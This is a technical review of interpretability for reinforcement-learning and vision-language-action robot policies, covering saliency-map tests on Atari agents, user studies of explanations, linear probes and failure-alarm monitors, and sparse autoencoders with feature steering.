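In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the valuable bricks at the top. The tunnel was bright on the saliency maps, which fits the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways with the tunnel intact. The saliency on the tunnel became weaker when it moved left and stronger when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the original pattern. The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position, which a general habit of aiming at tunnels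 doesn't explain. But the experiment didn't measure where the ball went, so the agent might have aimed at tunnels on the left too, even though the saliency there was weaker.

The second claim concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, so the agent may have used the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues held the displayed score fixed, counted it down from 3,000, or, every few steps, reset it to zero or replaced it with a random number. The agent did worse, usually because it died early, and some changes hurt its performance much more than others. Yet the saliency on the score hardly changed, and the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

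This result partly supports saliency maps. The displayed number has no effect on the game, so if altering it harms the agent, the agent was depending on it in some way, and the map had highlighted a real weakness. But the brightness didn't indicate how much harm each change would do.

The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, one of the five enemies showed a weak but statistically significant correlation between its distance from the player and its saliency (−0.275). When Atrey and colleagues moved that enemy closer or further away, the correlation nearly vanished (−0.028). The other enemies showed no meaningful effect either. The researchers conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it.

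### Using maps to find bugs

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro were more optimistic in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). They compared six gradient-based methods, two of them new, on four agents playing Breakout and Seaquest. They judged the maps by eye and called a method stable if its highlights appeared in most frames of a video. Guided backpropagation performed best. Plain gradients were noisy, and Grad-CAM missed some important features, such as the oxygen bar in Seaquest.

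Rosynski and colleagues also reject Adebayo and colleagues' claim that guided backpropagation merely detects edges. Stability can't show who is right, because a method that outlined everything on the screen would also be stable.

Rosynski and colleagues' debugging examples are better evidence. One network had two branches, one estimating the value of the state and the other the advantage of each action. It scored over 3,000 points despite several errors, so the score alone would not have revealed them. The maps suggested that only the advantage branch had learned anything, while the gradients in the value branch were strong but chaotic. The researchers then found two wiring mistakes in the value branch. They could confirm these in the code, so the diagnosis did not depend on whether the map was faithful. In another network, blank maps led them to layers that weren't learning, although printing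 the gradients showed the same zeros.

The usual reply to the critics is that researchers can use a map to form a hypothesis, then test it with an intervention or some other check. Atrey and colleagues recommend much the same thing, so the two papers disagree less than their titles imply.

### Saliency measured throughout training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced inspection by eye with measurement. They add up the relevance that falls on each object in the scene, average it over a fixed set of 50 inputs, and repeat this throughout training. (They call the result attention, but the networks need no attention mechanism.) For object $o$,

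$$h(o)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\;\sum_{k\in S}R_k(x)\sum_{p\in o}R_p^{(k)}(x).$$

$X$ is the set of inputs, and $S$ contains the units in the last hidden layer that together account for 90% of the relevance. $R_k$ is unit $k$'s relevance to the output, and $R_p^{(k)}$ is pixel $p$'s relevance to that unit. Since the inputs stay the same, any change in $h$ must come from the weights, which gives some of the same reassurance as the randomisation test.

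In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn $Q$-values, had about 60% of their relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with the actor-critic methods PPO and A2C. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their reward, while the actor-critic agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and a wall, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. In this case, the relevance map correctly predicted which agents would fail and which change would cause the failure.

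They also built a version of Pong with a second ball that brought no reward. The agents kept some relevance on the useless ball, and in trials where they could reach only one ball, they sometimes still went for the useless one.

For the games, Beylier and colleagues used a form of layer-wise relevance propagation equivalent to the z-plus rule. Sixt and colleagues found that the maps this rule produces are nearly independent of a network's later layers. This would be a serious problem if these maps were the only evidence, but the main findings held under three other saliency methods, and the behavioural tests don't rely on relevance propagation.

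The last case study is closer to robotics. A policy trained with PPO controlled a simulated human arm with 26 muscles and five joints, using vision and proprioception. In one task, the arm had to reach a joystick and use it to park a remote-controlled car. Relevance shifted from proprioception to vision during training, as the reward came to depend on parking the car rather than reaching the joystick.

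In another task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. Proprioception got more relevance than vision, and Beylier and colleagues suspected that the arm had memorised where the buttons were. When they trained new agents with buttons that moved, the buttons got significantly more relevance (p = 0.009). But these agents had barely learned the task, scoring −4.5 on average compared with 76.4 for fixed buttons, so the difference in relevance could come from unfinished learning. A more direct test of memorisation would be to train an arm with fixed buttons, then move them and see whether it presses the old locations.

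The relevance of proprioception also depends on the rule used at the first layer, which divides relevance among inputs according to their squared weights and ignores the current readings. A joint velocity near zero can therefore still receive relevance, which avoids one problem with Kim and Choi's results. However, the division depends on the units. If an angle were measured in degrees instead of radians, its weights would be about 57 times smaller and its squared weights about 3,300 times smaller, even though the network would behave identically. This problem affects comparisons between vision and proprioception much more than comparisons of the same input across training.

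Shared benchmarks are still rare. Saulières describes a 2024 benchmark by Xiong and colleagues for methods that rank inputs. It supplies environments, ready-made methods, and measures of fidelity, stability and computing time. Of the 238 works on explainable RL in Saulières's survey, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method.

### From Atari to a robot arm

The weight-randomisation test transfers easily to an arm. It needs only the network and some recorded observations, so nobody has to run the robot. Insertion tests can use recordings too, but they need a new score, because an arm policy that outputs continuous movements has no preference for a chosen action to measure. An obvious substitute is the distance between the original action and the action on the partly covered input,

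$$d_k=\big\lVert W\big(\pi(x^{(k)})-\pi(x)\big)\big\rVert,$$

where $W$ sets how much each joint counts. Someone has to choose $W$, and Kim and Choi's weighting by movement of the arm's end is one option.

Deletion is harder with proprioception because the readings are correlated. If a researcher instead changes the scene by putting a simulated arm in a new pose, the simulator updates the joint readings and the camera image together, which keeps them consistent. But this can't separate the effect of the readings from that of the image, so a test such as making the arm invisible is still necessary.

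Atrey and colleagues changed scenes in ways that preserved their meaning, such as shifting or mirroring a wall of bricks. They warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which accidentally alter something else important. These are hard to avoid with a robot arm. Moving a ball 20 cm to the left may require a different elbow position or bring a joint close to its limit, so a change in the saliency map wouldn't necessarily mean the policy had failed to recognise the ball. Atrey and colleagues also caution that repeated interventions would work poorly on recurrent agents, which can remember earlier frames. The Fetch and Jaco policies were recurrent.

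Physical tests are also slow. The Amidar experiment averaged 50 runs of 1,000 steps for each of five conditions (the unaltered game and four interventions), or 250 runs in total. At the Fetch task's 25 steps per second, an arm would need almost three hours of continuous movement to match this, plus the time to reset the scene 250 times. Experimenters also can't restore a real scene exactly, as they can a game in ToyBox. It seems sensible to run most interventions in simulation and repeat the few most informative ones on the real arm.

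The Atari results are therefore a good reason to test any claim about a robot-arm policy with an intervention before believing it, though they are much weaker evidence of how often such claims would be false.

### Do explanations help people?

A faithful explanation may still not help the person operating the arm to predict what it will do, find a fault, or decide when to stop it. User studies that test explanations of deep-RL arm policies for any of these purposes appear to be missing, or at least very hard to find. More generally, Saulières counts user studies in only 55 of the 238 works.

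The closest work on manipulation concerns what an arm can reach. In *Show Me What You Can Do* (2021), participants watched demonstrations by three simulated robots and then cleared a table with them. The study compared ways of choosing the demonstrations to see which helped people understand each robot's abilities better. Knowing an arm's reach helps people work beside it, but it doesn't explain why a learned policy produced a particular movement.

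*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) proposes showing people how a robot acts in the states that its learned policy treats as critical, instead of letting them watch it for a long time. Its user studies suggest that this leads to more appropriate trust. Besides asking people how much they trusted the robot, the researchers let them take control while it ran. Someone with well-judged trust should intervene only where the robot is likely to fail. These interventions are a better measure of appropriate trust than a questionnaire, because an explanation that made people trust a bad policy would also raise their reported trust.

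The most detailed results come from a strategy game. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 people who had never taken an AI course. They watched an agent make 14 decisions about what to attack. One of four groups saw only the game, and the others also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both.

The reward bars came from reward decomposition, which splits the reward into types and learns a separate $Q$ for each:

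$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c}Q_c(s,a).$$

For an arm, the reward types might be time and collisions. Suppose a direct path has a penalty of 8 for time and 4 for likely collisions, while a detour has penalties of 10 and 1. The totals are −12 and −11, so the agent takes the detour. The bars show that the detour's time penalty is two units larger but its collision penalty is three units smaller. Saulières mentions that Iucci and colleagues similarly compared two robot speeds across four reward types in a human-robot task.

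Afterwards, participants described how the agent made decisions, and researchers scored the descriptions. People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, seeing reward bars helped (p = 0.012), while the benefit of saliency maps was only marginally significant (p = 0.086).

The two explanations also helped people notice different things. The agent's learned estimates wrongly included penalties for harming its allies even when it was attacking enemies. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen reward bars. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps. These counts are suggestive, but Anderson and colleagues picked out four of 18 categories for their interesting differences, and some differences would appear by chance.

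Better descriptions did not clearly lead to better predictions. Participants guessed each attack before seeing it, and their accuracy varied a lot from one decision to the next. No group showed evidence of improving over the session. Saulières reports that in the 2020 version of the study, reward decomposition improved understanding but may have overloaded some participants.

Reward bars would need care on a robot arm. Anderson and colleagues' agent takes the action whose bars have the highest total, so the bars show the basis for its choice. In DDPG, a separate actor network chooses the action, so bars drawn from the critic could misdescribe that choice. A policy trained purely by imitation has no reward to decompose.

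In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants were able to match saliency maps to the Pac-Man clips they came from. The maps were therefore readable, though not necessarily faithful. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) reported two studies. The first gave each of 147 people one type of explanation and tested their understanding of the agent's preferences. The second let 50 people compare the types and say which they liked. Understanding and liking are worth measuring separately because people may not prefer the explanation that helps them most.

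A similar study on an arm could show people a scene containing a distracting object, with and without a saliency map, and ask whether the arm will reach its target. The Jaco policies trained without domain randomisation would make a good test case, because people who trusted the maps would probably be too confident in the policy whose map did not highlight the red cube.

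## Decoding what a policy's internal activity represents

Linear probes can test whether a network's activations encode a fact inferred from its inputs, such as whether the gripper is holding a cup. Saliency maps and Shapley values don't test this. Researchers have mostly probed vision-language-action models trained by imitation, and rarely arm policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### Building a probe

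To build a probe for whether the gripper is holding a cup, a researcher would:

1. Run the policy and record one layer's activations at every time step.
2. Label each time step 1 if the gripper is holding the cup and 0 if it isn't. In simulation, a short program can do this.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the labels from the activations, leaving the policy itself unchanged.
4. Test the model on episodes that played no part in the fitting.

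The probe's prediction is

$$\hat y=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ has one weight for each of them, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. If $h=(0.9,\,0.2)$, $w=(4,-1)$ and $b=-2$, the sum is 1.4 and the probability of holding the cup is 80%. To predict a quantity such as a distance, researchers leave out $\sigma$ and usually report $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

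The probe is linear because a large network could find a cup even in raw camera pixels, so its success on the activations wouldn't show that the policy had done any of the processing. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so any information it finds must already be there in a fairly simple form.

Testing on separate episodes matters because neighbouring frames are almost identical. If one frame is in the training data and the next is in the test data, a probe can do well by memorising.

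### Scores that look better than they are

If a cup is on the table in 95% of frames, a probe that always predicts "on the table" is 95% accurate without having learned anything about the cup.

Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the accuracy on "yes" frames with the accuracy on "no" frames. The useless probe gets 100% on one and 0% on the other, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. Another measure, AUROC, is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" frame higher than a randomly chosen "no" frame. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

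The F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" predictions that are right with the share of "yes" cases the probe finds, can also be misleading. If 80% of attempts succeed, always predicting success gives an F1 of 0.89. In *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Oh, Park and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a policy would complete its task, then repeated the training with shuffled labels. On one benchmark, the probes trained on shuffled labels still averaged an F1 of 0.87, but their AUROC was 0.47, no better than guessing.

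In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a stricter check for language models, called a control task. They gave each word a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which label. On a robot arm, a researcher could assign random labels to the objects. If a probe scored 95% on a real property and 90% on the random one, most of its success would be weak evidence about the policy.

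A probe can also pick up something that merely goes along with the property. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, designed several controls for this. They probed imitation-trained VLAs, including OpenVLA and π0.5, for how close a simulated arm was to succeeding. In a successful attempt of $T$ steps, the label at step $t$ was $0.99^{\,T-1-t}$, so it rose towards 1 at the end. In a failed attempt it was always 0. The data came from 1,400 attempts, and the scores below are for new attempts at familiar tasks:

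| Source of the probe's input | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.755 |
| π0.5 | 0.738 |
| DINOv2, a general-purpose image model | 0.690 |
| Random projection | 0.557 |
| Proprioception | 0.201 |
| Share of the episode elapsed | 0.033 |

The probes weren't relying on elapsed time alone. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by comparing pairs of moments from the same task and time step. The π0.5 probe gave the higher score to the moment with the higher label in about 92% of pairs, while shuffled labels gave chance results.

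But little of the result in the table is specific to robot policies. DINOv2 achieves most of the same performance, and even a random projection, which mixes its input with random weights, scores 0.557. Much of the information seems to be visible in the camera image. π0.5's best score came from its image encoder, which comes before the layers that combine the image with the instruction.

### Symbolic states in OpenVLA

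Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, tested whether OpenVLA's activations encode simple statements about the scene and the task. OpenVLA learned by imitation from nearly a million real-robot demonstrations, and the version they used was trained further on simulated pick-and-place tasks. Its language model has 33 hidden layers, counting the initial embedding, each with 4,096 numbers.

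The researchers tracked 224 statements about objects, such as whether a bowl was on a plate or a drawer was open, and 12 about actions, which covered whether the gripper had grasped an object and whether it should be moving towards one. They recorded five successful episodes for each of ten tasks and trained one object probe and one action probe per layer, 66 in all.

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was above 0.90 at most layers for both object and action statements, but significantly lower for both at layer 0, the embedding. They had expected object information to be clearest in early layers and action information in later ones, after the network has combined the image with the instruction, but they did not find this ordering.

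They attribute the missing pattern to the tasks being too similar. Every task involved moving one of two black bowls to a plate, and the other objects always started in the same places. This makes many statements easy to predict from other facts. For example, once the gripper has closed on a bowl, the arm should nearly always move towards the plate, so a probe could predict the second fact from the first.

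The 0.90 accuracy is also hard to interpret because Lu and colleagues report no score for always choosing the more common answer. They removed statements that were true in under 1% or over 99% of the training frames but didn't balance the rest, so always answering "yes" to a statement that was true in 98% of frames would score 98%. The score for always choosing the more common answer would be the same at every layer, so the low accuracy at layer 0 suggests that later layers add some information, but we can't tell how much.

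Lu and colleagues also connected the probes to DIARC, a system that reasons with explicit statements. DIARC could then detect a contradiction, such as a bowl that is apparently both on the plate and in a drawer. This is a sensible use for probes, but Lu and colleagues trained and tested them only on successful episodes. The study therefore doesn't show how accurate the probes are when something goes wrong, which is when a monitor matters most.

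### Progress probes as a failure alarm

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, built a monitor for π0.5 and tested it on failures. π0.5 learned by imitation, and its final training used 5,000 demonstrations of ten simulated tasks. The probe estimates what share of the task remains. In a successful demonstration of $T$ steps, the label at step $t$ is $1-t/T$, so it falls from 1 to 0.

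The alarm score is the difference between the probe's estimate and the share that should remain at that time:

$$s_t=\hat\zeta_t-\Big(1-\frac{t}{\mu}\Big),$$

where $\hat\zeta_t$ is the estimate and $\mu$ is the average length of a successful demonstration. If $\mu$ is 100 steps, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. An estimate of 70% gives a score of 0.3, which means that the arm is behind schedule. The alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold.

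On successful runs, the probe predicted progress with an $R^2$ of 0.83. A probe on PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0.5 was built from, reached 0.69. Much of the information is therefore available without robot training, though robot training seems to make it easier to decode.

In a test on 600 simulated attempts at six tasks, half of them failures, the alarm separated failed from successful attempts with an AUROC of 0.909, and failed from successful moments with 0.788. SAFE-MLP, a monitor trained on both failed and successful examples, scored somewhat higher, at 0.930 and 0.894. The progress probe needs only successful examples and takes about 0.03 milliseconds per reading.

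The probe does not warn very early. With the threshold set so that 5% of successful attempts caused a false alarm, it had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the episode, 19% by halfway, 54% by three quarters and 64% by the end. On average, the alarm came 60% of the way through the episode. These figures don't show whether the alarm came before or after the mistake. In the example that Bhardwaj and colleagues plot, it went off near the onset of failure, which might be too late to keep a bag of coffee from spilling.

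Because the formula includes elapsed time, it may also make the probe look more accurate than it is. With $\mu=100$, the score would rise from 0.5 at step 100 to 1.5 at step 200 even if the probe always output 0.5. If successful attempts stop when the task is done and failed ones run to the time limit, that score would still separate them well. Elapsed time can't explain the whole result, since a probe on the activations of another model, Robometer, scored only 0.61 with the same formula. But the study doesn't compare the monitor with elapsed time alone, which would show how much the activations contribute.

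On a real Franka arm with six tasks, the results varied more. AUROC for individual moments ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is much worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average of 0.78, though the six listed values average 0.72. They suggest that spilled beans are too small in the image to change the activations much. But when they held out three tasks at a time from training and tested the probe on those, the coffee-bean score was 0.84. Twenty attempts per task are probably too few to conclude much from either coffee-bean score.

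### Information that the arm doesn't act on

A probe with a perfect score still doesn't show that the policy uses the information. Imagine a layer with two activations. The first, $h_1$, is 1 if the instruction mentions milk and 0 if it mentions ketchup. The second, $h_2$, is the sideways position of the object that the arm usually picks up in this scene. The rest of the network computes the movement as

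$$a=0\cdot h_1+2h_2.$$

A probe can read the requested object from $h_1$ without a single error, but changing $h_1$ has no effect on the arm.

Zhang and colleagues used their success probe to choose among 16 candidate movements from π0.5, and success at pushing a plate rose from 26.7% to 44.3%. But the probe was part of outside software, so this doesn't show that π0.5 uses the information when it acts on its own. Some of the improvement could also have come from the simulator, because the software tried each candidate there first, ranked any that completed the task above the rest, and otherwise took the simulator's reward into account.

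Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found something close to the milk-and-ketchup example in real policies. They studied four models fine-tuned on demonstrations: two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. Jiang and colleagues kept the scene the same, with both objects visible and within reach, and changed the object named in the instruction, for instance from "pick up the ketchup" to "pick up the milk".

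The arms mostly went for the old object:

| Setting | Policy | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Real arm | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real arm | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

For the two VLAs, Jiang and colleagues then averaged the activations at the positions of the instruction's words and trained probes on these averages, using 60 combinations of scene and requested object in simulation and 36 in the real world. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning. The request for milk could therefore be decoded from the network's activations even when the arm picked up the ketchup.

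This is less surprising than it sounds, because the word "milk" is in the input at one of those positions. The probe mainly shows that the network retains the word, not that it has connected the word to the carton in the image. A harder test would be to predict the carton's position from the activations that produce the movement.

The policies did respond to language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% in the simulated tasks that vary the object, and from 98.0% to 11.7% in those that vary the goal. They also applied each policy's own output layers to its intermediate activations, which gives a rough idea of the movement the network is heading towards. Changing the instruction changed these decoded movements, but not necessarily towards the new object.

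The training data plausibly explains this. If a scene always appears with the same target, a policy can learn to pick the target from the scene without using the noun in the instruction. Consistent with this, the instruction activations varied mostly with the requested object before fine-tuning and mostly with the scene afterwards, although the object could still be decoded from them.

These experiments changed the words of the instruction without directly changing the activations, so they can't show where in the network the instruction loses its influence. Jiang and colleagues do not claim a causal mechanism. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* cites more direct evidence from Grant and colleagues, who found that injecting visual activations alone restored nearly the same behaviour when the prompt was empty. This result fits the idea that vision determines most of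 what these policies do.

### Visual history

Some VLAs receive the previous camera image as well as the current one. In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) used both probes and interventions to see what happens to the previous image in two sizes of Octo and a policy called CronusVLA, all trained by imitation. They fed the policies 250 pairs of consecutive images from recordings of real robots and computed the actions the policies would have taken, without moving an arm.

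A probe that recovers the previous scene might simply be reading the current one, since a cup rarely moves much between two frames. Liao and Cao therefore used two scores:

$$A_1=R^2\big(g(h),\,s_{t-1}\big),\qquad A_4=R^2\big(g(h),\,s_{t-1}-\hat s_{t-1\mid t}\big).$$

$g(h)$ is the prediction of a probe on the activations for the previous image, and $s_{t-1}$ describes the previous scene. $\hat s_{t-1\mid t}$ is the best linear guess at that scene from the current image. $A_1$ measures how well the probe recovers the previous scene, and $A_4$ measures how well it recovers the part that the linear guess misses.

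| Policy | $A_1$ | $A_4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Octo-Small | 0.389 | 0.019 |
| Octo-Base | 0.362 | 0.015 |
| CronusVLA | 0.142 | −0.011 |

Nearly all the information about the past that the probe can read repeats information about the present. For Octo-Small, the best result from 81 versions of the probe was 0.019. The test only covers what the previous image looked like, so a policy could still store something more abstract, such as its progress through the task.

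To find out whether history affects the action, Liao and Cao replaced the activations for the previous image with those from a different recording and measured the change in the action. Octo's actions are partly random, so they subtracted the change that occurs when nothing is replaced. They did this with the normal current image and again with the current image blacked out. In the results for Octo-Small, 0 means no effect and 1 means a full effect:

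| Layer | Normal image | Black image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.356 | 0.481 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.361 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.141 | 0.054 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.040 | −0.005 |
| 8 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.008 |

Replacing the history at layer 6 or later barely changes the action, even though a probe can still recover the previous scene from every later layer with an $R^2$ above 0.30. Some of the decline in effect is inevitable, because a later change has fewer layers left in which to affect the action. But layer 6 is only about halfway through the network, so the later layers could still have used the history and mostly didn't.

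Blocking the action-producing part of the network from attending to the history gave a similar result. The extra effect of a black image fell from 0.137 at layer 4 to 0.045 at layer 6 but never reached zero.

Liao and Cao conclude that Octo uses history only as a fallback, when the current image is almost entirely missing. Partially blocking or blurring the image made no significant difference, which supports this conclusion. However, the table shows that replacing the history at layer 0 had a sizeable effect even with a normal image. Octo seems to always use history a little in its early layers and to rely on it more when it lacks a usable image. The replacement history also came from an unrelated scene, so the mismatch may account for some of the effect.

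In CronusVLA, by contrast, the effect of history fell from 0.050 to 0.036 when the current image was blacked out. Its activations contain no more unique information about the past than Octo's do, so the probes alone would not have shown that the two policies use history differently.

Octo may represent so little of the past because it was trained by imitation. In most of these recorded demonstrations, the current image is enough to choose the next movement, and a search for pairs in which something had become hidden found at most 3 out of 250. Copying such demonstrations therefore requires little memory. The Fetch and Jaco policies that Dai and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning with domain randomisation did depend on memory. But those policies also differ from Octo in architecture, task and training data, so reinforcement learning isn't necessarily the cause.

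### Probes of policies trained by reinforcement learning

The closest early example is *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), which probed the memory of a policy that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning in simulations with varying physics. The policy never received the cube's size or the strength of gravity, so it could only infer them from how the cube moved. The probe was a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units, trained to predict from the memory whether each value was above or below average.

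Asking whether a value is "above or below average" is a good choice because always giving the same answer should be right only about half the time. However, the probe isn't linear, so it may compute some of the answer itself. The researchers treat the ability to read information about the physics from the policy's memory as strong evidence that the policy learns about its surroundings as it acts. The evidence would be even stronger if changing that information in the memory changed the hand's grip.

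The closest work on robot arms is by Oh and colleagues, who studied vision-language-action models (VLAs) trained by imitation and then further trained with PPO. The part of π0.5 that produces actions starts from random noise and refines it into a movement over several steps. A group of modules adjusts this part's activations according to the step number, and the modules' output doesn't depend on the camera image or the instruction.

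On the ManiSkill benchmark, training with PPO raised π0.5's success rate from 42.2% to 89.1%. When Oh and colleagues kept the new weights in the modules whose adjustments don't depend on the scene, and restored the old attention and feed-forward weights, success was still 87.5%. When they restored the old weights in those modules and kept the new attention and feed-forward weights, it was 49.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the scene-independent adjustment. The pattern was weaker in another policy, GR00T N1.5, where keeping only the new module weights gave 61.3%, compared with 90.3% for the full RL-trained policy.

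The probes predicted success from one module's outputs, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.98 for the RL-trained policies. This is some evidence about what PPO changed, but it can't show how the policy represents cups or obstacles, because those outputs contain no information about the scene.

*RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) probed for properties of the scene during RL training, but in vision-language models that play games rather than in robot-arm policies. Across 11 checkpoints, the probes became more accurate in the language layers and stayed about the same in the image encoder. RL tuning of a VLA might have a similar effect, which would be easy to check by running the same probes before and after tuning.

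Nobody seems to have published a probe of scene information in an arm policy trained entirely from reward, so it is unknown whether a linear probe could decode an object's position or an obstacle from such a policy's activity. It is also unclear whether training a policy on its own mistakes gives it a clearer internal sign that an attempt is failing, which would make alarms like the progress probe more reliable.

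Reinforcement learning might also help with the problem Jiang and colleagues found. If the milk and the ketchup are in the same scene and the reward depends on picking up the one named in the instruction, a policy that ignores the noun will lose reward about half the time. Repeating their experiment on a VLA after such training would show whether the arm had started to act on the word. The probe couldn't show this because it could already decode the word almost perfectly.

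## Sparse features inside robot policies, and what happens when they are changed

Unlike a probe, which finds only the properties that a researcher has thought to label, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. It splits a layer's activations into a large set of features, and researchers then work out what each one responds to. They can also change a feature while the arm is moving to see whether the policy depends on it.

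### Why one unit responds to several things

A network often has to represent more properties than it has units. If only a few of these properties matter at any moment, the network can represent each one as a direction in activation space, with the directions overlapping. Researchers call this superposition. Each unit then contributes to many directions, so the situations in which it is active can seem unrelated.

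Take a layer with two units and three features, each with a direction of length 1:

$$d_1=(1,\,0)\ \text{(gripper closing)},\qquad d_2=(0,\,1)\ \text{(arm rising)},\qquad d_3=(0.6,\,0.8)\ \text{(bowl nearby)}.$$

The first unit responds both to a closing gripper and to a bowl. An activation of $(1.2,\,1.6)$ could come from the bowl feature at strength 2, or from the closing-gripper feature at strength 1.2 together with the rising-arm feature at strength 1.6. Both descriptions reproduce the activation exactly, but an SAE is designed to favor the bowl description because it uses one feature instead of two.

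An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation $h$ into feature strengths $z$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

$$z=\max(0,\,W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=\sum_i z_id_i+b_{\text{dec}},\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|.$$

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty. $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. With $\lambda=0.1$, the bowl description has a penalty of 0.2 and the other has 0.28. The directions $d_i$ have a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

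Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths. In the example, suppose the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With $k=1$ it keeps only the 2.0, and the decoder returns $2\times(0.6,\,0.8)=(1.2,\,1.6)$.

Preferring few features assumes that the network itself uses only a few at a time, which may be wrong. If the gripper really was closing as the arm rose, this SAE would still activate its bowl feature.

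### Editing a feature without breaking the policy

Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation. Researchers can choose the multiple directly or scale the feature's current strength by a factor $\alpha$:

$$h'=h+c\,d_i\qquad\text{or}\qquad h'=h+(\alpha-1)\,z_i\,d_i.$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ removes the feature, and $\alpha=1$ leaves the activation unchanged. In the example, $\alpha=1.5$ adds $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and makes the activation $(1.8,\,2.4)$. Unlike scaling, adding a fixed multiple of the feature's direction can switch the feature on when its strength is zero.

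Both formulas keep the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture. Losing that part can sharply reduce a policy's success. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin and colleagues tested two imitation-trained VLAs on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, replacing their activations with the SAE's reconstruction and changing nothing else. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68.0% to 34.8% when they did this at its last layer, and to almost zero at three earlier layers, even though the reconstructions accounted for at least 91% of the variance in the activations. π0.5's success rate stayed above 95% at every layer they tried.

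OpenVLA chooses each of its seven action numbers from 256 bins, so a small error can put a number in the wrong bin. Failed runs typically stalled, because when the arm doesn't move, the policy gets the same observation and repeats its mistake. *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, by Grant and colleagues, reports the same failure in OpenVLA at every layer but the last. The problem largely disappeared in OpenVLA-OFT, a version that outputs continuous numbers.

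Grant and colleagues also found that the effect of averaging activations depends on the model. When the SAEs encoded the average over action positions instead of each position separately, π0.5's success fell from 81% to 3%, but X-VLA's rose from 51% to 80%. Much of the damage may come from replacing the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction. In a single matched test on X-VLA, averaging gave 3.3% success with this replacement and 100% when the researchers only added the SAE's edit to the original activation.

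### How a feature gets its name

Researchers can name a language model's features by reading the passages that activate each one most. A robot policy outputs movements, so they need another way to name its features.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, took names from the policy's vocabulary. They studied single neurons because an SAE needs a lot of training data, which is scarce in robotics. A transformer's feed-forward layers compute

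$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is how active neuron $i$ is for the current input and $w_i$ is a fixed direction, called its value vector. The network's output stage can turn any such direction into a score for every word it knows. For one neuron in π0, the top words were all forms of "tough" and "strong".

Häon and colleagues sampled ten neurons from each layer and looked for a pattern shared by at least four of each neuron's top 30 words. They found such patterns about as often in π0 as in the vision-language model it came from, even though π0 outputs only actions. The words describe what a neuron pushes the output towards, but not when the neuron is active on a robot.

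Grant and colleagues took names from tasks. For a concept such as "bowl", they compared each feature's activation in tasks with and without a bowl:

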